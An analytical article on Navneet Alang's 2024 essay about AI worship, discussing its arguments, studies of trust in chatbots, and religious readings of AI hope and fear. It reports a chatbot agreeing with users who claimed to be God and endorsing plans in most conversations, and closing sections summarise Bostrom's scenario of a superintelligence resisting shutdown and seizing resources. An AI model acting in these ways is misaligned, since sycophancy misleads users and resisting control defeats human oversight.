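# Navneet Alang's "No god in the machine": the argument of a Guardian long read on AI worship

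## The essay, its author and its readers

"No god in the machine: the pitfalls of AI worship" is an essay by the Canadian technology and culture writer Navneet Alang about the hopes and fears that people attach to artificial intelligence (AI). The Guardian published it as a long read on 8 August 2024. The Canadian magazine The Walrus had first published it on 29 May 2024 under the title "AI Is a False God".

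Alang (2024) argues in *AI Is a False God* that the danger of AI lies less in a machine seizing power than in people believing the hype and handing the machine authority. The mistaken belief that AI is intelligent, he writes, leads people to "outsource an array of social and political functions to computer software". He contrasts his view with those of two groups. One group, whose best-known member in the essay is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, fears superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom has warned of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The other group, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expects technology to solve every material problem.

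Neither quarrel makes Alang a sceptic about the technology itself. He thinks AI is overhyped, but that it probably belongs with the printing press and the internet among the inventions that change how people see the world. He also grants that AI can kill. His example is Lavender, a system that Israel's military has used to mark people as targets for air strikes, and he is troubled by the reliance on software to draw up the list. His thesis is that misplaced trust is a greater concern than runaway machines. That could hold even if AI proves powerful, but it would be weakened more by evidence that capable systems do grave harm without anyone trusting them too much.

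### Publication

Alang wrote the piece as the O'Hagan Essay on Public Affairs, an annual, research-based essay on the economic, social and political realities of Canada. The editors of The Walrus commission it, and Peter and Sarah O'Hagan fund it in honour of Peter's late father, Richard. Little of the text is about Canada. Alang quotes the president of Microsoft Canada on the coming "era of AI" and names the country's housing and toxic drug crises among the problems that computing power will not fix, but the AI companies he discusses are American.

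The research consists largely of conversations with academics. Alang draws on six of them:

- Robin Zebrowski, a cognitive scientist at Beloit College
- Raphaël Millière of Macquarie University, who works on consciousness and AI
- Kristin Andrews of York University, who studies animal intelligence
- Leif Weatherby of New York University
- Damien P. Williams of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte
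- Todd McGowan of the University of Vermont, who works on film, philosophy and psychoanalysis

Alang also reports on a two-day press visit to Microsoft's headquarters. He includes no response from Bostrom and Andreessen, the two men who represent the views he opposes. They appear only through their own writings and, in Andreessen's case, through another writer's account of a dinner at his house.

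The piece has had three titles. The Walrus (2024) printed it as "Dream Machines" in its July/August 2024 issue. In a fundraising note for the magazine, Alang said it was the cover story and that it "could have found a home only in The Walrus", referring to the shrinking number of Canadian outlets for long essays. The Guardian gave the piece its third title and used the same one for the podcast version, a 33-minute recording that *The Audio Long Read* (2024) dates to 27 September 2024.

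All the versions have a subtitle that warns against hype, but their emphasis differs. The Walrus opens with the warning. The Guardian's introduction to the recording of *No god in the machine* starts with "a panic about computers gaining power over humankind" and then turns to the hype, so listeners first encounter the essay as a reply to people who fear AI. The Guardian also added the word "worship" to the headline. In the Walrus text, Alang writes of God and faith, and the nearest thing to "worship" is in the caption to the illustration, which shows AI as an otherworldly baby with worshippers. The designer Marian Bantjes made it with the image generator Midjourney.

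On 22 July 2024 The Walrus corrected the essay, which had mistakenly described a walk through Microsoft's silicon lab in Redmond as a walk through a data centre. The correction does not affect the argument. Quotations from the essay follow the Walrus text, and the Guardian's wording may differ.

### The author

Alang came to AI from literature and the internet. *Navneet Alang*, an author note in the Canadian online magazine Hazlitt, says his doctorate was "technically in English Literature, but was really just about Twitter". The degree is from York University in Toronto, according to *Dr. Navneet Alang*, a staff profile from his time as a contract lecturer at Toronto Metropolitan University, where he taught a course on critical and opinion writing in autumn 2024. The profile also lists him as a contributing columnist for the Toronto Star who writes about technology, food and drink, and identity.

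Before that he was the technology columnist at The Week, as LowestRates.ca's *Navneet Alang* notes. The Week's *Navneet Alang* lists his columns on Amazon's plan to put its voice assistant, Alexa, everywhere, on what streaming algorithms do to art, and on Smart Compose, the Google feature that finishes a user's sentences, which he thought bad for language. Another column has the headline "Technology did more good than harm this decade". His view of technology companies was mixed, and he is similarly balanced in the 2024 essay, where he allows that technology "can, after all, also have liberating effects".

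In an earlier essay directly relevant to the Guardian piece, Alang describes asking Alexa about the weather while alone in an unfamiliar city. When it told him rain was coming, he thanked it without quite knowing why, and it replied, "No problem." L. M. Sacasas quotes his reaction in *The Consolations of a Technologically Re-enchanted World*. Alang felt "a little jolt of pleasure" because the reply was close enough to the outline of human communication to make him less lonely for a moment. The essay then discusses anonymous confession apps and social media posts that seem addressed to nobody. Alang concluded that digital technologies work best as "a canvas for our desires", and that people who post confessions imagine an "ideal Other" who will understand them completely.

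The Alexa essay already contains two parts of the 2024 argument. The first is that a machine that talks like a person can draw a human response, even from somebody who knows what it is. The second is that what people find in the machine comes in large part from what they want. In the Alexa essay they want a sympathetic listener, whereas in "AI Is a False God" they want truth from a chatbot. Alang explains the chatbot's appeal with a psychoanalytic idea about figures whom people assume to have knowledge.

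Religion does not appear in the passages that Sacasas quotes from Alang's Alexa essay. Sacasas introduces it, remarking that an earlier age would have understood the yearning Alang describes as "a deeply religious longing". He also goes from sympathy to knowledge, adding that the empathetic Other might tell people what they need to know about themselves, and that the promoters of Big Data promise an Other that knows people better than they know themselves. Both ideas appear in Alang's 2024 essay. It is unclear whether he took them from Sacasas or had already expressed them elsewhere in the Alexa essay.

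### Language models and ChatGPT in spring 2024

Alang mostly uses "AI" to mean large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and converts them to numbers. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could follow. After "the cat sat on the", for instance, "mat" should get a high probability and "of" a very low one. When the prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Over an enormous number of examples, these adjustments build up internal patterns that capture grammar, style and many facts. To write an answer, the model produces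 one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process.

Alang describes only the first stage of making a system like ChatGPT, in which a model learns patterns from text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, describes two further steps. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. In system integration, they combine one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, filters and web access. Alang's account is sound as a short explanation for general readers, but the missing steps affect how much his examples prove.

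Alang gives two examples from his own use of ChatGPT. When he asked for a story about a sentient cloud who was sad that the sun was out, it produced a fable in which the cloud, Nimbus, finds a corner of the sky and makes peace with the weather. Alang found the result "surprisingly human", if not exactly good, and thought it would entertain his five-year-old nephew. When he asked for a biography of himself, ChatGPT wrote that he was born in India and studied journalism at Carleton. He was actually born in the UK and studied English at York. Alang attributes the errors to the program putting "the right pattern" ahead of the right response.

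The errors look like those of a model predicting likely text. Carleton has a well-known journalism school, and Canadian journalists are likely to have journalism degrees, so a model with little text about Alang himself could easily fill in these typical details. But a system that first looks up the person on the web may succeed where a model answering from training alone fails. Alang does not say which version he used or whether it could search, so his story is good evidence of how a language model can go wrong but weaker evidence of what the whole product could do.

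On 13 May 2024, sixteen days before The Walrus put the essay online, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new model called GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it matched the company's previous best model on English text and code and could take in any mix of text, sound, images and video. It could answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average, roughly the pace of human conversation. The older voice mode took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds, depending on the model, because it passed each remark through three separate programs, which also lost the speaker's tone of voice. OpenAI released only the text and image abilities that day and promised the new voice mode to paying users within weeks.

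The larger change for most people was in what they could get without paying. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* that more than a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week. Free users would now get answers that drew on the web as well as the model. They could also have ChatGPT analyse data, discuss their photographs, summarise uploaded files and remember things from earlier conversations. Once they reached their usage limit, ChatGPT switched them back to the older and weaker GPT-3.5. Two people who tried ChatGPT in the week the essay came out could therefore have been using quite different programs.

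Developers have since trained models to work through a problem in explicit steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 such systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Alang's remarks on what chatbots do badly, such as his verdict that their prose is "lifeless and generic", describe the programs of early 2024. His claims about why people trust a chatbot do not date in the same way, because they are about people rather than the programs.

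### Responses

Few public responses to the essay are on record. The fullest is a blog post of 14 June 2024, *AI Agnostic* (2024), whose writer was already leery of AI and reports that "halfway through the article, I realized my leeriness was agnosticism." Most of the post consists of long quotations, with a line or two of comment between them. The blogger agrees that AI-generated writing is poor, but is less sure than Alang that human beings are different, noting that plenty of them "fail at pattern recognition" too. The blogger finds people more troubling than AI, which is close to Alang's own conclusion, but does not argue for this view.

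The futurist and conference speaker Mark van Rijmenam summarised the Guardian version in *AI: The New God or Just Another Gadget?* The four-paragraph digest restates Alang's argument without testing it, and the same page advertises van Rijmenam's own AI platform for summarising articles. He closes by asking whether people are letting technology dictate their values or using it to enhance them, which is a milder question than any Alang asks.

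We Count, an inclusive design project, lists the essay among its learning resources. Its entry, *No God in the Machine*, links to the Guardian text of 8 August 2024. We Count places the essay under AI ethics and policy, rates it as intermediate reading, and gives it tags including fairness, bias and trust. A one-sentence summary calls the article a deep dive into current perspectives on AI and does not assess its argument.

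No published letters or extended rebuttals have come to light from Bostrom's or Andreessen's side of the argument. This is too little evidence to show whether the essay was popular or ignored. Neither The Walrus nor the Guardian has given readership figures, and the Guardian's decisions to republish and record the essay are evidence of what editors thought of it.

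## Why people treat a chatbot as an authority

Alang's explanation of AI worship is mainly about people. Chatbots use language fluently, so people assume that a mind is producing it. Nobody can fully follow what the programs do, so this supposed mind seems mysterious. The programs can also do some of what people call thinking, which makes the impression hard to dismiss, although there is no sign that they want anything. The figures who used to settle what was true have lost much of their standing, so people turn to chatbots instead and start handing them decisions that ought to stay with society. Each of these claims could be true without the next, so they need separate tests.

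### Two computers from fiction

Alang frames the argument with two stories, one of which is Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God". In it, Tibetan monks believe that humanity exists to write down all the names of God, who will end the universe once the list is complete. The job would take 15,000 years by hand, but a computer finishes it in three months. The two engineers who brought the machine think the belief is nonsense. As they ride back down the mountain, the stars go out. Alang reads the story as depicting the computer "as a shortcut to objectivity or ultimate meaning", which he thinks is part of why AI fascinates people.

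He then suggests that a better model is another computer, Deep Thought in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives "42" as the answer to life, the universe and everything. Alang takes the joke to mean that no statement or list could contain the meaning of life. When people ask AI about it, he writes, the problem is the question rather than the answer.

Clarke's story fits the argument less well than Adams's. The monks are right, the computer does exactly what they wanted, and the sceptics are wrong. Alang returns to the story near the end and reads it as a warning, arguing that when the monks sped up a slow spiritual task, they erased the act of faith that had sustained them. This reading requires the labour to matter more than the list, but Clarke's monks want the list finished.

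### Language, mystery and thought

The cognitive scientist Robin Zebrowski told Alang that chatbots seem human because "the only truly linguistic things we've ever encountered are things that have minds." From that experience, people infer that anything that uses language fluently has a mind. Alang connects this habit to the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. A machine that fools enough interrogators counts as showing intelligence, so the test judges intelligence by language alone.

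But people can trust a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants truthfully whether their adviser was ChatGPT or another participant. The ChatGPT group still rated its adviser as far more rational and trustworthy than the other group rated its human advisers. These ratings don't show whether people also sensed some sort of mind behind the text.

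Leif Weatherby of New York University told Alang that the models seem mysterious because they process so many permutations of data that no single person can grasp them. Alang concludes that the "black box" hides scale and brute computing power, not an inscrutable mind. Scale is probably not the whole reason, because even a small neural network can be hard to interpret when training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights. But this supports Alang's point that being unable to explain a program is no evidence of its wisdom.

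It is less clear that a sense of mystery makes people defer. In a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily users, 82% said so, but they averaged only 49% when judging whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Many regular users seem to overestimate their understanding of AI more than they are awed by its strangeness.

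Alang also takes seriously the possibility that chatbots do something like thinking. Raphaël Millière, who works on consciousness and AI, pointed out to him that people form the idea of a pet fish by combining their knowledge of pets and fish, keeping some features and dropping others. Generative models can similarly combine the Toronto skyline with the style of the impressionists. Alang finds related ideas in twentieth-century theory. The philosopher Jacques Derrida held that each word gets its meaning from other words, as in a dictionary, and the folklorist Vladimir Propp broke folk tales down into standard parts. If human meaning and storytelling work partly by recombination, a machine that recombines patterns resembles human thought to some degree.

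Kristin Andrews, who studies animal intelligence, says that animals remember how to get food and recognise objects without necessarily being self-aware. By that standard, AI can be intelligent too. But Andrews sees no evidence that AI has an identity, a will or desires. Zebrowski suspects that having a body shapes how people think and what they think about. Alang concludes that moral judgement depends on things AI lacks, including dignity and desire.

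Alang allows that AI may be intelligent in Andrews's sense, but he later blames the assumption that it "is in fact intelligent" for people's willingness to hand it social functions. This is a difficulty for his thesis. The argument works better if the mistake is to infer authority from ability. A program may recognise patterns better than any person and still have no standing to decide who gets a job. AI's lack of desires may even encourage this mistake, because it can make AI look like an impartial judge.

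### The subject supposed to know

Alang explains why people want such a judge with a concept that Todd McGowan pointed out to him, the "subject supposed to know" of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan developed it in his 1964 seminar, published in English as *The Four Fundamental Concepts of Psychoanalysis*, to describe what happens between a patient and an analyst. The patient arrives with puzzling symptoms or dreams and assumes that the analyst knows what they mean. The analyst does not know in advance, because the meaning has to emerge from what the patient says. But the assumption gets the patient talking and produces transference, the strong feelings that patients direct at their analysts. By the end of a successful analysis, the patient no longer believes that the analyst had the answer all along.

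McGowan extends the idea from the consulting room to society, where people such as teachers, clergy, leaders and experts are supposed to know. Alang argues that these figures have lost credibility along with religion, liberalism and democracy, and cites conspiracy theories, the anti-vaccine movement and the spread of racist pseudoscience. People who feel that nothing is true anymore then turn to AI as "the impossibly logical mind that can tell us the truth".

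The concept suits chatbots in one respect, because Lacan thought an analyst's authority depends on what the patient supposes the analyst knows, not what the analyst really knows. A program could therefore hold the same position without understanding anything. Alang departs from Lacan by treating the supposition simply as an error. Lacan considered it a useful illusion, provided that the patient eventually gives it up. The equivalent question for a chatbot is whether people learn to stop supposing that it knows.

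### Bias, hiring and Lavender

When people hand decisions to software, Alang expects it to repeat the prejudices of the past. Damien P. Williams told him that models learn from what is and what has been. Williams said that an AI asked for a picture of a doctor yelling at a nurse will make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. Google's attempt to correct such patterns in its chatbot Gemini produced images of "diverse" Nazis. Alang adds that algorithms used for credit scores and hiring have reproduced racial bias, though he names no system or study. These examples give good reason to doubt that AI is objective, but only credit and hiring involve somebody delegating a decision. A stereotyped picture can do harm even if the viewer doesn't treat the program as an authority.

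His gravest example is Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system. The main account is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army depended almost entirely on the system early in the war in Gaza. At its peak, Lavender's list of suspected militants held up to 37,000 people, and the army could bomb them in their homes. Fortune (2024) explained that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' claims.

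One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the officer describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. The army did this knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, judged them "at least partially consonant". In both accounts software gathers the information, but they differ on how carefully analysts then checked it.

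Alang sees in the military's reliance on such a list "the same desire for an objective authority figure" that leads others to place their hopes in superintelligence. He has some support from an officer quoted by The Conversation, who said that "the machine did it coldly", and that this made the work easier. But an army that accepts a known error rate does not think its software infallible. Commanders wanted targets quickly and had approved using the lists without requiring thorough checks. If the officers' account is right, Lavender is strong evidence that people will give software terrible power, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they have lost faith in human authorities.

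### Experiments on following AI advice

ChatGPT wrote a biography of Alang that got his birthplace, university and degree wrong. It was unlikely to fool him, because he already knew the facts. A stranger would have had no reason to doubt the same confidently written paragraph, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know.

In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth was a question the student had been unsure about. An assistant that had been right on the first four persuaded 95% of students to change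 their answer to the fifth, and one that had been wrong on all four still persuaded 61%, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

In the later experiments, people learned which assistants were reliable only when they got feedback. With feedback, they sided with reliable assistants 67% of the time and with unreliable ones 21%. These figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because some of the later experiments ended on questions that people had felt sure about. Without feedback, assistants that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and those that had always been right 38%, but the researchers found no reliable advantage for either. Trust also tended to start high and fall only when people saw mistakes. The results fit Alang's worry about misplaced confidence, but the instructions in the first experiment mentioned only "an advisor", so the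 results show how well a model can argue regardless of what people think of AI.

A wrong answer from AI can change what people do even when no argument comes with it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined only 6% of the time. Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, against 27.5% for those without. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without, again with no money at stake.

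Small payments for right answers and fines for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The researchers leave the cause open. People may have trusted the AI, or having a ready answer may have made guessing feel easier, and only the first explanation resembles a belief that the machine knows.

There is also evidence that people discount AI advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right three times in four, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. They trusted the AI both too little and too much because they were poor at telling when it was wrong.

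High opinions of AI do not always change behaviour either. In the study by Maier and colleagues, some of the 572 participants had to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, differences too small to be statistically reliable. ChatGPT endorsed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People thought advisers were less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them. Such an adviser seems closer to the sympathetic listener in Alang's earlier essay about Alexa than to a god.

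The experiment closest to Alang's idea of an all-knowing machine is in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which gave people a choice based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the person will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The prediction is already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Yet over 40% of participants took only Box B, as if their choice could still affect the AI's prediction, when in fact the AI made none. When a random device filled the box, between 15% and 26% took only Box B.

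In the study that asked, participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, a modest estimate for behavior that looks like faith. Taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, even for somebody who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. (If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, one box is worth 3*p* dollars and two are worth 4 − 3*p*.) Those who took one box did not rate the AI's accuracy reliably higher than those who took both did. They were, if anything, more knowledgeable about AI, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

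### Reliance and reverence

Nearly all these experiments measure reliance, meaning whether people act on what the AI tells them. To support Alang's title, they would have to show that people regard AI as a higher authority and not merely as a convenient source. People can rely on a tool without worshipping it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation into the wrong street.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closest to measuring both. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They rated dependence on a scale whose top level was for people who could not get through the day without the chatbot. On a second scale, for "authority projection", the top level was for people who treated AI as a "sovereign or divine authority". Some users called it "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission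 for basic decisions. Such severe cases occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations, though they were much rarer than severe vulnerability, which users seemed to show in one in 300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would mean over 10,000 severe cases daily. In another group of conversations, people claimed to be prophets or God themselves, and the chatbot agreed.

Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about reverence in *Prompts and Prayers*, where they coin the word "GPTheology" for treating chatbots as semi-divine oracles. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums on futurism, AI, philosophy and Christianity. A language model extracted 7,857 statements with a religious or spiritual meaning and grouped similar ones together. The four main themes were apocalypse, salvation, prayer and ritual, and conflict with established religion.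 The researchers compare a prompt to a prayer, and accepting an unexplained answer to accepting a mystery of faith.

The posts show that some people talk about AI in this way, but they can't show how many, because the researchers found the posts by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "Church of AI". They also searched for "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", which describe ordinary use, but counted the results towards prayer and ritual. Many of the posts are jokes. One user claimed to be polite to chatbots so that the AI revolution would spare them. The researchers write that a "growing" number of enthusiasts see AI as quasi-divine, but their data include no comparison over time and so don't support this.

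Surveys give a better idea of numbers, although the answers vary with the question. DeRose (2026), in *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, describes "a small but devoted group", citing an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 11% of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from it and 6% currently did. Barna, a research firm that studies American religion, reports in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) that 48% of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, while 83% worry about it misinterpreting scripture. But when Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans what AI should do, 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Most did not want it making decisions on how to govern the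 country either, though people may hand power to software without meaning to.

### Could the claim about lost authority be false?

As Alang states it, the claim that people turn to AI because older authorities have failed is hard to refute. Trust in chatbots can be read as people finding a new god, and distrust as another sign that nobody believes anything anymore, so either would fit the claim. He also remarks that every age has its great loss, which makes it difficult to identify a time when people should have searched less for a replacement.

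If the claim is right, people who have lost confidence in experts, clergy and leaders should defer to AI more than people who have kept it, and AI should have an advantage where human authority has faded. The existing evidence offers little support for either prediction. In hypothetical versions of the box problem, about a job interview, a phone coupon and freelance work, Naito and Shirado found that a human expert's prediction swayed people more than an AI's. People gave up the guaranteed benefit in 36.6% of cases with the expert, 26.7% with the AI and 10.6% with no prediction. Barna found that 34% of practising Christians consider AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30% of all US adults. This small gap does not suggest that people turn to AI because they have left the church.

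Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% versus 65%). But the human advisers in both this experiment and the donation study were other participants, so neither compared AI with the teachers, clergy and experts McGowan has in mind. A direct test would first ask people how much they trust such figures, then give them advice from a chatbot and a real expert, both of them sometimes wrong. If the people who trusted human authorities least followed the chatbot no more readily than everyone else, that would be strong evidence against Alang's explanation.

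## Whether hope and fear of AI share a religious structure

Readers could easily move from the word "worship" in the Guardian's headline to the larger claim that people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to destroy humanity follow the same religious pattern. Several scholars of religion have argued something close to this, but Alang does not go that far.

Early in the essay, Alang reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants an assistant that "knows absolutely everything about my whole life", including every email and conversation. The next paragraph gives Nick Bostrom's warning that the fate of humanity could depend on what a superintelligent machine does. Near the end, Alang writes that once the old authorities have faded, "one is left looking for a new God". A reader could easily connect these passages and conclude that Altman's hope and Bostrom's fear are both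 forms of faith.

Alang does not argue that hope and fear of AI share a religious structure. He attributes the desire for an objective authority to technology enthusiasts and to the military behind Lavender, both of whom trust the machine. People who fear AI would not fit this description well, because they argue that nobody should trust such a machine with power. Lacan's "subject supposed to know" may help explain why people believe a chatbot, but it does not explain why they would dread one. Even Altman's assistant is questionable as a god, because it would know everything about one person but take that person's orders.

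### The apocalyptic pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. For both, alienation comes from having a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Technological evolution takes the place of God's plan. They expect machine intelligence to improve exponentially until it overtakes human intelligence, an event they call the Singularity. People will then copy their minds into machines, live forever as software, and "resurrect" the dead by simulating them.

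Kurzweil himself described the work as a "spiritual quest", so the comparison with religion comes not only from outsiders. But Geraci does not think robots inevitably inspire apocalyptic ideas. Followers of Shinto in Japan find sacred power in manufactured objects as well as in nature, and priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots. Robots had a place in religious life there without any promise that they would end the present world.

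Other scholars extend the pattern to people who worry about AI. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen use the historian David Noble's phrase "the religion of technology" to describe AI enthusiasts' utopianism, their wish to escape the body and their fervour for godlike beings. They also criticise discussions of "alignment", the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. In their view, these discussions project a myth of a barely controllable robot God and draw attention away from corporate power.

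Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI can be seen as a millenarian project, one that expects an imminent transformation of the world. Their reason is that a machine equal to human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. The comparison with groups who keep predicting the second coming is fair, but AI developers, unlike those groups, can point to intermediate results such as the gold-medal scores in mathematics.

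Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* states most directly the claim that hope and fear of AI share a religious structure. George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital computing, thought his mathematics would reveal the mind of God. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky dismissed the soul but looked forward to moving minds from ageing bodies into machines. Labowe-Stoll argues that today's optimists and pessimists both inherit this tradition, treat superintelligence as inevitable and almost transcendent, and neglect the harm that AI does now. However, the history is mainly one of hope, and many pessimists do not treat superintelligence as inevitable, since those who campaign to ban it must think it can be prevented.

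The sociologist Stef Aupers found both hope and fear among people working on advanced computing. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he describes four months of fieldwork in Silicon Valley in 2001 and about 40 interviews with such people. One programmer told him, "I will become a god!" Others said that complex software felt alive and behaved in ways they could not predict, and spoke of a "Frankenstein fear".

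Aupers traces the hope to a belief that technology could solve every problem, including death. He explains the fear with an idea from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who thought that people resort to magic when they face a natural world they can neither understand nor control. Programmers had begun to feel this way about their own programs. If Aupers is right, hope and fear may both have led to religious language in Silicon Valley, but they started from different beliefs.

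### Literal worship

A few people mean the religious language literally. The best-known case is Way of the Future, a church founded by Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars. According to Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski told the US tax authorities that the church would promote "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In a 2017 interview with Wired, he said "god" was the obvious word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean a god who causes lightning or hurricanes.

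Levandowski closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, just over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was relaunching it and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Aupers mentions other groups, such as Theta Noir, which trusts AI to save humanity from evil, but concedes that the evidence for AI religion is largely anecdotal. These groups look to AI for guidance or salvation, so they are examples of worship but not of the fear that Bostrom represents.

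The nearest thing to a religion of fear is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. It imagines a future AI that wants to do as much good as possible and could have done more if it had existed sooner. To encourage people to build it quickly, the AI tortures forever anyone who knew about it and did not help. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls this "AI hell". The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the subject. Labowe-Stoll says he did so because he feared the idea might be true, but Epstein quotes Yudkowsky's concern that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

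The Basilisk story includes judgement, eternal punishment and a duty to convert others, but it poorly represents what people who fear AI generally believe. Anyone who took it seriously would have a reason to build superintelligence as fast as possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom want developers to be far more careful.

Executives' remarks are weaker evidence of belief. Labowe-Stoll reports that in 2024 Altman told developers in London that working on advanced AI felt like "being on the side of the angels", a common phrase that many people use without believing in angels. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that "religion will be in trouble" if people create other thinking beings, according to The Independent. He was predicting that people would feel less special, not proposing that they worship those beings.

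Geraci has a financial explanation for some of the talk. In Value The Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, he says the language has changed little since he began studying it, but it used to be "very weird" and is now everywhere. Twenty years ago the fantasy made little money, but now, he says, Altman has a financial incentive to claim that human-level AI is close.

Religious leaders also talk about AI without revering it. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

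### Bostrom's paper clips

Bostrom's argument does not need religious vocabulary. It begins with the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. A system could be extremely good at finding ways to achieve things and still have almost any goal, including making as many paper clips as possible. Certain steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, would help it achieve whatever goal it had. If the system were far more capable than people, it could take these steps against their wishes. It could do so without hating anybody, because people would be in its way or made of materials it could use.

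Alang summarises much of this correctly. He explains that the machine would treat people as an obstacle because they might switch it off or use up resources needed for more paper clips. But he leaves out the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, so a reader may wonder why such a clever machine would keep making paper clips. He also shortens a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, omitting its comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom likens the relationship between people and superintelligence to that between animals and people, not to that between people and God.

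Alang describes the "control problem" as the fear that AI will undo any defences people build into it. Bostrom uses the term for the practical question of how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Defences are one possible answer, and another is to give the system goals that would make it safe even if it could escape.

Set beside the pattern that Geraci describes, the paperclip scenario matches only in part:

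| Element | Jewish and Christian apocalypticism | Moravec and Kurzweil | Bostrom's paperclip scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior being | God | Superintelligent machines, which people join | A superintelligent machine |
| End of the present age | Soon, by God's plan | Soon, through inevitable progress | Possible, but people may prevent it |
| Salvation | For the righteous | For people who upload their minds | For nobody |
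| The body | God replaces it with a glorified one | People leave it behind | The machine may use it as raw material |
| Moral meaning | Good defeats evil | Mind overcomes the body | None |

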